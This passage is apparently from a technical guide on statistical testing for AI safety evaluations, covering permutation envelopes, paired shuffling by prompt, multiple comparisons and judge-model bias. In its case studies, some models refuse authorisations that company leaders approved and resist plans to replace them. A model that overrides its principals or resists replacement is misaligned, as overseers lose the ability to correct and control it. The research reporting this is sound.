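The procedure needs many shuffles. With 190 pairs, the smallest limit is 0.00026, and a p-value can be that low only with at least 3,799 shuffles. The standard error of a p-value near that limit is more than half the limit with 9,999 shuffles and about a fifth of it with 99,999. The computation grows with the square of the number of groups, as *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests for Assessing Covariate Balance* (2026) notes for similar tests. Comparing 20 models with 99,999 shuffles per pair takes 19 million shuffles of 400 scores, which is still feasible. An evaluator can run them with a separate call to `GET.distrequal()` for each pair.

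The loss of power is a more serious drawback. For five models with 200 responses each, the smallest p-value limit is 0.005. At that limit, if one model in a pair has no severe outputs, the other needs between nine and twelve for the test to detect a difference, depending on how much the nine thresholds overlap.

A popular shortcut is to run an overall test and, if it rejects, test every pair at the uncorrected 5% level. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* warns that this fails to control false alarms with more than three groups, and that the problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. With three groups, if one is very different and the other two are equal, only one pair can give a false alarm, and it does so 5% of the time. If one of five groups is very different and the other four are equal, the overall test rejects almost every time, and the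 six uncorrected tests among the equal groups give at least one false alarm about 20% of the time.

### Closed testing and step-down methods

Closed testing can find more differences than Holm's correction, but it requires many more tests. An evaluator who wants to report a difference between A and B must reject every hypothesis that implies they are equal. With four models, there are five of these:

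- A, B, C and D are all equal.
- A, B and C are equal.
- A, B and D are equal.
- A equals B, and C equals D.
- A equals B.

The evaluator tests each of these hypotheses separately at the full 5% level, shuffling labels only among models that are equal under that hypothesis. For "A equals B, and C equals D", the evaluator shuffles labels between A and B and, separately, between C and D.

The method has strong control because one hypothesis on the full list always describes exactly which models are equal. An evaluator can falsely report a pair as different only by rejecting this true hypothesis, and its test rejects it at most 5% of the time. *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control* emphasises that any valid test can be used for each hypothesis, which would include a global envelope test.

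*Closed testing using surrogate hypotheses with restricted alternatives* calls pairwise comparisons among several groups the most common use of closed testing. Full closed testing involves 14 hypotheses for four models, 51 for five, 115,974 for ten, and about 52 trillion for 20. It is therefore practical for a few models but not for a large leaderboard.

*Step-down* methods avoid most of this work. The evaluator compares the most extreme observed gap with the most extreme gap in each shuffle. If that gap is significant, they remove its comparison and test the next gap against the most extreme remaining gap in each of the same shuffles. Holm's correction is a simple version that uses Bonferroni limits and ignores the overlap between comparisons.

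A step-down method gives strong control only if the shuffles remain correct for the comparisons still in the test, whether or not the models in the other comparisons differ. Pooled shuffling of many models does not meet this requirement. In the 20-model example, removing the 36 real differences would slightly raise the false-alarm rate, because the limit becomes looser while the shuffled gaps remain too small. *Simultaneous inference for multiple marginal generalized estimating equation models* gives a similar warning about a single-step test whose reference distribution is correct only when every null hypothesis is true.

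Step-down methods can also need more permutations than an envelope. Mrkvička and Myllymäki (2020), in *False discovery rate envelopes*, tested each day of the year for a warming trend in a Czech reservoir between 1979 and 2014. With 7,000 permutations, a global envelope found a significant trend on 24 days and a step-down method on 17. With 2,000, the envelope's result was about the same, but the step-down method found no significant days.

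### Naming the scores

The methods so far establish that two models differ somewhere on the scale. To say where, an evaluator needs strong control across thresholds as well. Goldman and Kaplan obtain it for two samples:

1. For each sample and each score $r$, they compute a range of plausible values for the true distribution function. With $n$ observations, of which $k$ are at or below $r$, the range runs from the $a$-quantile of a Beta$(k,\ n+1-k)$ distribution to the $(1-a)$-quantile of a Beta$(k+1,\ n-k)$ distribution.
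2. They report a difference at every score where the two ranges do not overlap.
3. They choose $a$ by simulating pairs of samples from one distribution, so that the ranges fail to overlap anywhere in at most 5% of the simulations.

The third step ensures only weak control. To get strong control, Goldman and Kaplan use the fact that the decision at score $r$ depends only on the two samples' shares at $r$. If the true functions agree at some scores and differ at others, replacing one with the other would make them agree everywhere without changing the chance of a false alarm at the scores where they already agreed. With that replacement, the chance of reporting a difference at one or more scores is at most 5%, so the chance of a false alarm in the real case is also at most 5%.

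In a simulation of the one-sided version at the 5% level, with 200 observations per sample, the false-alarm rate was 4.9% when the distributions were identical and 3.1% when they agreed only in the lower half.

The method can find differences in separate parts of a distribution. In an experiment on door-to-door fundraising, 10 people received the advertised wage and 13 received an unexpectedly higher one. At a family-wise error rate of 9.3%, the distributions differed significantly between 8 and 14 dollars raised and between 21 and 26 dollars, but not in between.

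Goldman and Kaplan assume observations are independent within and between samples, so the guarantee does not cover two models that answer the same prompts. They also assume continuous distributions, and the method is conservative with whole-number scores.

The guarantee applies to the share of responses at or below a score, but not to quantiles such as the median. In a counterexample with samples of 6 and 12 observations, the same method falsely reported different medians 14.6% of the time, although the nominal rate was 5%. An evaluator can therefore report that model B has a larger share of responses above 7 than model A, but can't conclude from the same evidence that B's median is higher.

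This proof does not cover a permutation envelope, because the envelope's band at one threshold depends on the scores at other thresholds. Goldman and Kaplan note the same problem for another permutation test, which may still have strong control, though this is harder to prove.

When two models are compared using the extreme rank, the chance that any threshold where their true functions agree gets a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. Each threshold's p-value is the share of curves whose extreme rank over the whole scale is at least as extreme as the observed curve's rank at that threshold. The proof uses the usual reasoning behind Westfall and Young's procedure, applied to score distributions. It first considers only the thresholds where the true functions agree, and merges all the scores that lie between neighbouring ones. The merged scores have the same distribution in both models, so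 shuffling them is valid, and the 5% limit holds for p-values based on these thresholds alone. Including the other thresholds when computing the extreme ranks can only increase the p-values, so the limit still holds.

This argument does not hold exactly for the band drawn with the extreme rank length. If a real difference at threshold 9 causes the observed curve to be set aside, the curve can also fall just outside the band at threshold 3 without being extreme enough there. With thousands of shuffles, the discrepancy should usually be small, but the threshold p-values are safer for naming the scores at which models differ.

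With several models, the evaluator should compare these threshold p-values for every pair with $0.05/m$, where $m$ is the number of pairs. Five models form ten pairs, so the limit is 0.005. Holm's looser limits are valid for identifying which pairs differ, but not for identifying the scores at which they differ, because a pair that truly differs at threshold 9 can still produce a false alarm at threshold 3.

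### False discovery rate envelopes

An evaluator who is looking for leads may prefer to limit the share of false reports. Mrkvička and Myllymäki developed an envelope for this purpose and included it in GET. It starts from a pointwise envelope, whose edges at each threshold are the $k$-th smallest and $k$-th largest of the shuffled values. With $N$ curves, the pointwise error rate is $g = 2k/N$. If there are $m$ comparisons and no real differences, about $mg$ of them should leave the band by chance. The estimated false discovery rate is therefore

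$$\frac{mg}{\text{number of exits}}$$

with the denominator set to 1 if there are no exits. The construction has three steps:

1. Find the narrowest band for which this estimate is at most 5%, and count its exits, $r$.
2. Estimate the share of comparisons with no real difference as $\hat\pi_0 = \frac{(m-r)/m}{1-g}$, or 1 if that is smaller.
3. Find the narrowest band for which the estimate in the formula is at most $0.05/\hat\pi_0$.

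Suppose five models give 90 comparisons, and the first step ends with a pointwise error rate of 1% and 20 exits. Chance would produce about 0.9 exits, or 4.5% of the 20. The estimated share of comparisons without a difference is 0.79, so the limit rises to 6.4% and the final band can be somewhat narrower.

For the reservoir, this envelope found a significant trend on 35 days, compared with 24 for the family-wise envelope. The extra days included a period in summer.

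An exit from this band is weaker evidence than an exit from a family-wise band, because the 5% limit applies to the reported points as a group, not to each one. False exits also tend to cluster, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so one study may have none and another several.

Mrkvička and Myllymäki tested the method on two groups of ten simulated curves with 200 points each. They varied the true difference, the error distribution, the correlation and the number of shuffles, which gave 495 cases, and ran each one 2,000 times. The recommended version kept the false discovery rate within its limit in every case. An older method by Storey and Tibshirani far exceeded the limit when the points were correlated. Mrkvička and Myllymäki prove that their estimate $\hat\pi_0$ is conservative, but not that the whole procedure controls the false discovery rate. They note that a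 proof would have to assume independent tests, which is unrealistic for points on a curve.

Those simulations compared two groups, so they did not test the effect of pooling many models. In the 20-model example, suppose the evaluator tests only one threshold and finds all 36 real differences. The final band then has a pointwise error rate of about 1.2%. With pooled shuffling, the difference between the two equally bad models falls outside this band about 27% of the time (again an illustrative calculation). When it does, only one of the 37 reported differences is false, so the false discovery rate stays below 1%.

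To compare means pairwise, an evaluator can instead test each pair separately and apply Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure. Liu, Leung and Shao (2017), in *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that this controls the false discovery rate asymptotically under weak conditions, even though the pairs share data. They use t-tests with a separate variance for each model, which avoids the pooling problem.

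False discovery rate envelopes are a poor basis for a release decision, because harmless differences at low scores make it easier for a comparison to leave the band at severe ones. If 30 of the 90 comparisons leave the band at low scores, the pointwise error rate can rise to 1.7% everywhere, 30 times the Bonferroni level. A developer could then hold back a model over a chance excess of severe outputs that would have stayed inside the band without those harmless differences. It is better to use such an envelope to choose pairs and scores, and then test them on fresh responses with a family-wise method.

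## Shuffling correctly when models answer the same prompts

The envelope test for score distributions assumes that every response is an independent draw. Konstantinou and colleagues state this assumption, and `GET.distrequal()` relies on it when it shuffles scores freely between models. Most safety evaluations violate this assumption. Evaluators usually give every model the same prompts, so that no model gets an easier test, and they often collect several responses to each prompt. Responses to the same prompt tend to be more alike than responses to different prompts, because some prompts draw harmful answers from nearly every model and others from none.

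The evaluator needs to change only the shuffle. The guarantee still requires exchangeability, but how the evaluator collected the responses determines which relabellings satisfy it.

### What to shuffle in each design

| Design | What to shuffle | Hypothesis | Where the conclusion applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random prompts for each model | All responses, freely | The models have the same score distribution over all possible prompts | New prompts from the same source |
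| Shared prompts, one response per model | Model labels within each prompt | Swapping the models' scores on a prompt leaves their joint distribution unchanged | New prompts if these are a random sample, otherwise these prompts |
| Shared prompts, many responses per model | Single responses within each prompt | The models have the same score distribution on every one of these prompts | These prompts only |
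| Shared prompts, many responses per model | Each model's whole set of responses to a prompt | Swapping the sets on a random prompt leaves their joint distribution unchanged | New prompts if these are a random sample |
| Groups of related prompts | All of a model's responses to a group, together | The same, for a random group | New groups if these are a random sample |

When each model answered different prompts, free shuffling still works, unless the models answered each prompt several times. In that case, the shuffle must keep all the responses to a prompt together.

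When models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can swap model A's score on prompt 17 with model B's score on prompt 17, but not with B's score on prompt 18. If each model has 20 responses to prompt 17, the evaluator can either pool the 40 responses and randomly assign 20 to each model, or keep each set of 20 together and swap the sets between models. These two shuffles test different hypotheses and can give very different p-values.

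For two models, swapping whole sets is simple to carry out:

1. For each prompt $i$, compute the gap between the models' empirical distribution functions, $D_i(t) = \hat F_{A,i}(t) - \hat F_{B,i}(t)$, from the responses to that prompt alone.
2. Average these curves over the prompts to get the observed curve.
3. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, reverse the sign of $D_i(t)$ at every threshold, which is the same as exchanging the two sets.
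4. Average again, repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and build the envelope as before.

In R, if `D` has one row per prompt and one column per threshold, the code is:

```
obs <- colMeans(D)
sim <- replicate(9999, colMeans(sample(c(-1, 1), nrow(D), TRUE) * D))
global_envelope_test(create_curve_set(list(r = 1:9, obs = obs, sim_m = sim)))
```

The same code works when each model gives one response per prompt. For related prompts, each row holds the curve for a whole group of prompts. If the groups differ in size, the evaluator should enter sums instead of averages, so that every prompt keeps its weight.

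### How free shuffling goes wrong

Free shuffling can hide a real difference. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 prompts once. Both give a severe output, meaning one that scores 7 or more, on 30 prompts, and only B does on six others, so B has 36 severe outputs and A has 30. Free shuffling gives a p-value of about 0.50. When labels move only within prompts, the 30 shared failures don't affect the result, because swapping two severe outputs doesn't change either model's count at this threshold. The other six prompts can be labeled in 64 ways, and 2 of those assign all six severe outputs to the same model, so the p-value is 0.03.

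*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced this idea to language model evaluation as *paired standard errors*, calculated from the difference between the two models' scores on each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can help on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For typical models near 50% accuracy, scores must differ by about 12 percentage points to be significant without pairing, and by about 8 with it. Averaging many answers to each question as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

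The shuffling has to pair scores by prompt, not just by topic. When Mandujano Reyes grouped the questions of a knowledge test only by subject, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores was 1.57 percentage points, close to the unpaired figure. Accounting for each question lowered it to 1.30. Shuffling within a risk category such as "cybercrime" would likewise recover little of the lost power.

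Free shuffling can also raise false alarms. This happens when each prompt has several responses and the difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose that two models exceed a threshold equally often over all possible prompts, but A does so more often on some prompts and B on others. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the true gap across prompts, and $\sigma^2$ the variance from sampling one response from each model. The *intraclass correlation* of the differences is the share of their variance that comes from the prompts:

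$$\rho = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses per model to each, the variance of the average gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right) = \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma^2}{nK}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction on the right would be the variance if all $nK$ differences were independent. With 20 responses per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the bracket equals $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$. The real standard deviation is then 2.19 times the assumed one, so the usual limit of 1.96 assumed standard deviations is only 0.89 real ones. Chance alone exceeds that limit about 37% of the time, although the test's nominal error rate is 5%.

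Shared difficulty works in the opposite direction, because it widens the freely shuffled gaps. The table shows the false alarm rate of free shuffling at a single threshold, for an intraclass correlation of 0.2. The columns give the correlation, across prompts, between the two models' true rates of exceeding the threshold. (These are illustrative calculations that use a normal approximation and assume that both models' rates vary equally.)

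| Responses per prompt | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| 20 | 37% | 33% | 13% |

When the false alarm rate is far below 5%, the test has less power than it could have. With one response per prompt, free shuffling therefore avoids excess false alarms but has low power if the same prompts are difficult for the models. With 20 responses per prompt, it produces too many false alarms in every column.

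### These prompts or new ones

Shuffling single responses within each prompt removes the effect of shared difficulty but treats the prompts as fixed. In the example with 20 responses and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, a test using this shuffle would find a difference about 40% of the time. These findings are correct for the prompts tested, because the models do behave differently on them. They become false alarms when an evaluator presents them as evidence about other prompts, over which the models are equally safe on average. Swapping whole sets of responses avoids this error because the shuffled curves then include the variation caused by the prompts.

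Wang separates the same two sources of variation into *data noise* (from the choice of questions) and *prediction noise* (from sampling the answers). On MATH500, a mathematics test for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, which implies an intraclass correlation below 0.2. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on software tasks, the ratio was about one sixth, which implies a correlation of about 0.03. Even with a correlation that low, shuffling 20 single responses within each prompt would give a false alarm in about 11% of evaluations where the models are equal on average. Wang's data measure only whether answers are correct, and the variation could be larger for harmful answers.

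The narrower hypothesis is sometimes the right one to test. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are published in advance, so that only those questions matter. In safety work, a developer might want to know whether an update changed the model's responses to a fixed list of known attacks. Most evaluators, however, use their prompts to represent a much wider range of misuse. Miller explicitly treats the questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population". Safety prompts are rarely a random sample, since experts or language models write them. A conclusion about new prompts therefore applies, at best, to prompts that the same people or models might have written by the same process.

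Swapping whole sets also has a weakness. It tests whether the gaps are symmetric around zero, which is a stronger hypothesis than an average gap of zero. Suppose that B exceeds a threshold 4 percentage points more often than A on 95% of possible prompts, and 76 points less often on the other 5%. The average gap is zero, but a sample of 24 prompts has a 29% chance of containing none of the unusual ones. With enough responses per prompt, all 24 gaps then point the same way, and the test result strongly but wrongly indicates that B is worse. No shuffle can correct for prompts that are missing from the sample. With one response per prompt, this problem does not arise at any single threshold, because each difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, so an average of zero implies symmetry.

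### Related prompts

Evaluators often write several versions of one scenario, and the responses to these versions are not independent either. Miller adapted *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences, to this case. If $d_{ic}$ is the difference between the models on question $i$ of cluster $c$, and $\bar d$ is the average over all $n$ questions, the paired and clustered standard error is

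$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_i (d_{ic} - \bar d)\Bigr)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring the sum, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another. Swapping whole clusters produces shuffled gaps with almost the same standard deviation as the formula gives. The only difference is that swapping does not subtract $\bar d$, which has no effect if the observed gap is zero.

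The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that an Anthropic model's score had a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 if the questions were treated as independent. DROP is therefore about as informative as a test with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering increased the standard error by only 10%.

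Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) apply the same reasoning with a permutation test in *BioDisclose*, a safety benchmark that measures how much dangerous biomedical detail five commercial models reveal. They wrote 24 scenarios, four in each of six risk domains, and turned each into 20 prompts by varying the pretext and the wording. Every model answered all 480 prompts once. To compare two models, they calculated the share of each model's responses that gave detailed or complete instructions in each scenario, then took the difference. They randomly reversed the signs of the 24 differences, which is equivalent to swapping the two models' responses to all 20 prompts in a scenario together, and applied Holm's correction across the ten pairs of models.

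Nine of the ten pairs differed significantly. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which revealed detailed information in 36.7% and 49.2% of their responses, respectively (p = 0.056). Holm's correction left this p-value unchanged because it was the largest of the ten, so the result depends entirely on which unit is shuffled. Shuffling the 960 responses freely would have given a p-value of about 0.0001. The published confidence interval for the gap implies a variance about 3.5 times as large as free shuffling assumes, so at this threshold a nominal 5% test using free shuffling would have given false alarms about 30% of the time. These estimates are calculated from the published figures. The result is borderline in any case, since the confidence interval runs from −24.0 to −0.4 points and just excludes zero.

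Zhu and colleagues limit their conclusions to differences that are consistent across these scenarios, not all possible misuse requests. They tested only one of the three thresholds on their four-level scale. An envelope built from the same sign reversals could test all three at once. This would be informative for DeepSeek and Qwen 3.7 Max, whose distribution functions cross. Qwen gave detailed or complete instructions more often (64.0% of responses versus 49.2%), but DeepSeek gave complete ones more often (5.8% versus 4.0%).

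Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) faced a more extreme version of the problem in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. They trained versions of one language model on different written principles. The "virtuous" version learned to act on its own ethical judgement, and the "subordinate" version learned to defer to human authority. In one evaluation, each model works as a company's email agent. An expert has warned in writing that a plan is unlawful or unsafe, the company's leaders have overruled the expert, and the model must decide whether to send the authorisation. There were only ten such prompts, but each model answered each one 240 or 270 times, for a total of 2,460 responses.

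For a claim about one prompt, the 240 responses are independent draws, and Del Pinal and colleagues test them that way. For the pooled comparison, they run a paired t-test on the ten per-prompt differences because, as they point out, ten prompts do not provide 2,460 independent observations. The subordinate model sent the authorisation in 63.0% of its responses and the virtuous model in 8.5%, and the test gave a p-value of 0.0000003.

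Their results also show that differences between models can vary by prompt. A third model, trained only on a one-sentence instruction to be virtuous, had almost the same pooled rate as the full virtuous version (8.7%, p = 0.91). But it authorised an unlawful pay deduction more often (9.3% against 4.1%) and a risky drug launch less often (37.1% against 48.3%). Both differences were significant at the 5% level before any correction for multiple comparisons.

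It can be hard to tell which prompts belong together. In another evaluation by Del Pinal and colleagues, a model learns of a decision that affects it, such as a plan to replace it, and can accept or resist. They treat the prompt as the unit, with 48 prompts in each of five categories. But the prompts in each category come from the same six fictional organisations, each combined with eight different goals. The virtuous model resisted more often than the subordinate one, both overall (with a published p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-43}$) and in each of the six organisations. If only the organisations count as independent, reversing the signs of the six organisation-level differences gives a p-value of 0.03. The direction is the same, but the evidence that it would hold in other organisations is much weaker.

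A reasonable rule is to swap the largest unit that the evaluator would replace when writing a new version of the evaluation. In *BioDisclose*, that unit is the scenario if the claim covers only the six risk domains. If the domains represent biomedical risk in general, the unit is the domain, and six domains are too few to compare ten pairs of models.

### When there are few prompts

Swapping whole sets between two models gives $2^n$ arrangements for $n$ prompts or clusters. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore $2/2^n$:

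| Prompts or clusters | Arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value | Could pass Holm's smallest limit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 | No comparison |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 1 pair |
| 9 | 512 | 0.0039 | 10 pairs (5 models) |
| 13 | 8,192 | 0.00024 | 190 pairs (20 models) |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 0.0000001 | Any realistic number |

With ten or so prompts, the evaluator should list every arrangement once instead of drawing them at random. In the email-agent evaluation, all ten differences between the virtuous and subordinate models have the same sign, so the sign-reversal test gives its smallest possible p-value, 0.002. More responses per prompt would not lower that minimum. The t-test gives a much smaller p-value, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and ten differences are too few to check this. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM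 Evals*, warn more generally that error bars based on normal approximations are unreliable for small benchmarks.

The shortage of arrangements can also affect large evaluations in the severe tail. With one response per prompt, the gap at a threshold depends only on the prompts where the two models' scores fall on different sides of it. If 200 prompts produce five such disagreements at threshold 6, there are effectively 32 arrangements at that threshold, and the p-value for that threshold alone cannot fall below 0.063.

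Two other ways of shuffling allow small p-values with few prompts, but they change what the test can show. Shuffling individual responses within each prompt gives an enormous number of arrangements, even with five prompts, but the conclusion then applies only to those five. Shuffling five models together gives 120 orders per prompt, so three prompts are enough for a p-value below 0.001, but the result does not show which models differ.

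The real solution is to write more prompts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, having each model answer every question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference that an evaluation can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6 points. For a fixed total number of responses, collecting one per prompt gives the most precise conclusion about new prompts. Repeated sampling is worthwhile when good prompts are expensive to write, or when the evaluator needs to know how often a model fails on a particular prompt.

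## Judge errors and prompt wording that look like model differences

Writing more prompts reduces sampling error but does not correct the judge model's errors. If the judge scores one model more harshly than another, the two models' score distributions really differ, and a permutation test that detects this has worked correctly. The evaluator would be wrong, however, to report this as a difference in safety.

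### A false alarm from a good judge

Suppose that models A and B both give harmful responses 1% of the time. The judge flags 90% of the harmful responses from either model. It also wrongly flags 2% of A's safe responses and 5% of B's, perhaps because B discusses a dangerous topic at length before declining to help. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the true and the measured rate:

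$$\text{measured rate} = f + (s - f) \times \text{true rate}$$

Here $s$ is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and $f$ is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rates are 2.9% for A and 5.9% for B. With 1,000 responses from each model, $z$ is about 3.3 and the p-value is about 0.001.

More data makes this worse. The band around zero narrows, but the expected gap stays at 3 percentage points (the figures below use a normal approximation):

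| Responses per model | Typical $z$ | Chance of a false alarm at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 10.3 | Over 99.9% |

An envelope has the same weakness at every threshold. Shuffling within prompts does not help either, because B's style is similar across prompts. The bias can also hide a real difference. If A's true harmful rate were 4.4% and B's were still 1%, the measured rate would be 5.9% for both models.

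When harm is rare, wrongly flagging safe responses affects the measured harm rates much more than missing harmful ones. In the example, about 69% of A's flagged responses and 85% of B's are safe. If the judge instead wrongly flagged 2% of safe responses from both models, but caught 90% of A's harmful responses and 60% of B's, the measured rates would differ by only 0.3 points.

Errors that affect both models equally shrink a real difference, here by 12%, which reduces the test's power somewhat, but they do not create a difference where none exists. The envelope's limit on false alarms therefore still applies to true harm if the judge's errors depend only on how harmful a response is, and not on its style or which model wrote it.

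Judges do react to style, however. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) produced ten versions of each response to 300 questions, many about advice in regulated fields such as finance. The versions kept the response's meaning but changed its tone, length or structure. Six judge models usually gave the versions the same safety verdict, but their consistency was much lower after allowing for agreement by chance. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses, so the study shows that style can change a verdict but doesn't measure how much this favours one model over another.

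### High agreement with humans is not enough

Evaluators often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. In the example, the judge would agree with a perfect rater on 98% of A's responses and 95% of B's. Most of that agreement is easy to achieve because nearly all the responses are safe. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the two models together, it is only 0.32.

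A high kappa does not rule out false differences between models either. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Ian Arawjo simulated groups with equal human scores and gave them judge scores with varying amounts of bias and noise. In some scenarios the bias was the same for every group, so it canceled in comparisons, and in others it differed between groups. Arawjo ran nine standard tests at the 5% level, each in 2,046 scenarios with 200 simulated datasets per scenario. On raw judge scores, the tests gave false positives 15% to 17% of the time on average.

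On real judge scores, the rate was 57% to 97%. This is close to a worst case because Arawjo used a different judge model for each group, which an evaluator comparing AI models would normally avoid.

For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest when weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was between 0.80 and 0.90. The false-positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

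The reason is that noise lowers agreement but also makes a bias harder to detect. Suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge rates B's responses 0.3 too high. With 200 responses per model, a noisy judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.45 with the true ones produces a false alarm 27% of the time. A more precise judge with the same bias and a correlation of 0.89 produces one 76% of the time. (This is an illustrative calculation, not one of Arawjo's results.)

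The same problem occurs with real essays. Arawjo took 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). On a random sample of 120 essays, the average score from six judge models had a kappa of 0.66 with the raters, conventionally called "substantial" agreement. Yet the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), mainly because the judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

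### Correcting the judge with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small sample of human scores to correct a large number of machine scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For each model, people score a random sample of the responses, and the judge scores all of them. The corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \bar H_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{rest}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

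where $\bar H$ is the human average, $\bar J$ is the judge's average and $\lambda$ is a weight. Because the sample is random, the judge's bias is on average the same in both terms of the bracket and cancels. This works for any fixed weight, whatever the cause of the bias. The best weight is close to 1 for an accurate judge and close to 0 for an uninformative one.

A valid test has to allow for the uncertainty in the estimated bias. Subtracting the estimate and then treating every adjusted score as if a person had given it ignores that uncertainty. *Prediction-Powered Inference* reports that an earlier method, which adjusted machine labels and then treated them as real ones, gave confidence intervals that missed the true value too often.

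With the correction, Arawjo's nine tests had average false-positive rates of 4.4% to 5.3% on simulated data and 4.3% to 5.9% on real judge scores. For the essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays for people to score, the corrected test found a difference 5.0% of the time.

The correction gains little when harm is rare. If people label $n$ of a model's $N$ responses, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from

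$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2 (1 - n/N)}$$

human labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.27 for A and 0.13 for B. With 100 human labels per model, the judge's 1,000 verdicts raise the effective number to only 133 for A and 113 for B. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using. A judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags only 5% of safe ones thus fails the test for B.

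Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per group, but that is too few when harm is rare. In a sample of 30 of A's responses, the judge has a 53% chance of making no errors, in which case the sample shows no bias to correct.

People could instead check every response that the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. For B, that would mean about 59 flagged responses and, say, 100 others. If the analysis counts each of those 100 about nine times, to represent the unflagged responses that nobody checked, the standard error of B's harmful rate is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 for 159 labels drawn at random from all of B's responses. The weighting is essential. In Arawjo's simulations, an analysis that treated non-random labels as random gave false positives up to 59% of the time.

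Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates directly to certify that one model's harmful rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The judge would then flag 9.25% of responses from a model exactly at the limit. If the error rates were known exactly, a model with 10,000 judged responses would pass at the 5% significance level only if the judge flagged less than 8.8% of them. If the error rates were estimated from 500 human-labeled responses, 50 of them harmful, Feng and colleagues' formula would lower that threshold to 7.5%, which corresponds to a true harmful rate of 3.0%.

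This method has less power than prediction-powered inference in their experiments, but it shows what kind of errors the judge makes. It does not directly compare models. An evaluator who adapted it to do so would have to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, because the difference between those rates causes the false alarm.

### Correcting a whole envelope

Because a distribution function is an average over responses, the same formula can correct its value at any one threshold:

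$$\tilde F(t) = \hat F^{H}_{\text{sample}}(t) + \lambda\left(\hat F^{J}_{\text{rest}}(t) - \hat F^{J}_{\text{sample}}(t)\right)$$

The superscripts show whether the scores come from people or from the judge. An evaluator could apply this correction at all nine thresholds and build an envelope from the corrected curves. There appears to be no published test of this idea, so what follows is reasoning from the method's assumptions.

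The exact guarantee no longer applies. Some responses now have both a human score and a judge score. If the judge is harsher on B, these pairs of scores have different distributions for A and B even when the models are equally harmful, so the labels are not exchangeable. Arawjo notes that a corrected rank test similarly has "no exact finite-sample null distribution", and uses simulations to check its error rate.

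The approximation could still be good for two models with the same number of human-labelled responses and the same number of unlabelled ones. The evaluator would shuffle the labelled and unlabelled responses separately, using the same fixed weight each time. If the models are equally harmful, the corrected gap averages zero, and in large samples the shuffled gaps have nearly the right spread. With unequal numbers or several models, the spread can be wrong, as it was for pooled shuffling in the 20-model example. The severe tail is the hardest part, because the human-labelled sample may contain no severe responses. The corrected curve can also fall below 0 or decrease from one threshold to the next, which a real distribution function cannot do.

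The closest published method is a corrected permutation test for a single mean difference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses it to compare pairs of translation systems on the same texts, randomly reversing the signs of the differences between their scores. In simulations with few human labels, the permutation test was more reliable than a corrected test based on the normal distribution, which gave too many false positives.

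Their test assumes that the human and judge differences are jointly symmetric around their true averages. This fails for a single threshold with one response per prompt. The judge's difference on each prompt can then only be −1, 0 or 1, and if all three values occur, the distribution cannot be symmetric around an average of, say, 0.03. The corrected test would again be only approximately valid, in large samples.

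An evaluator who needs an exact test can build the envelope from the human scores alone, as long as the raters don't know which model wrote each response. This discards the judge's scores, but when harm is rare, they saved few human labels anyway.

### The judge's instructions

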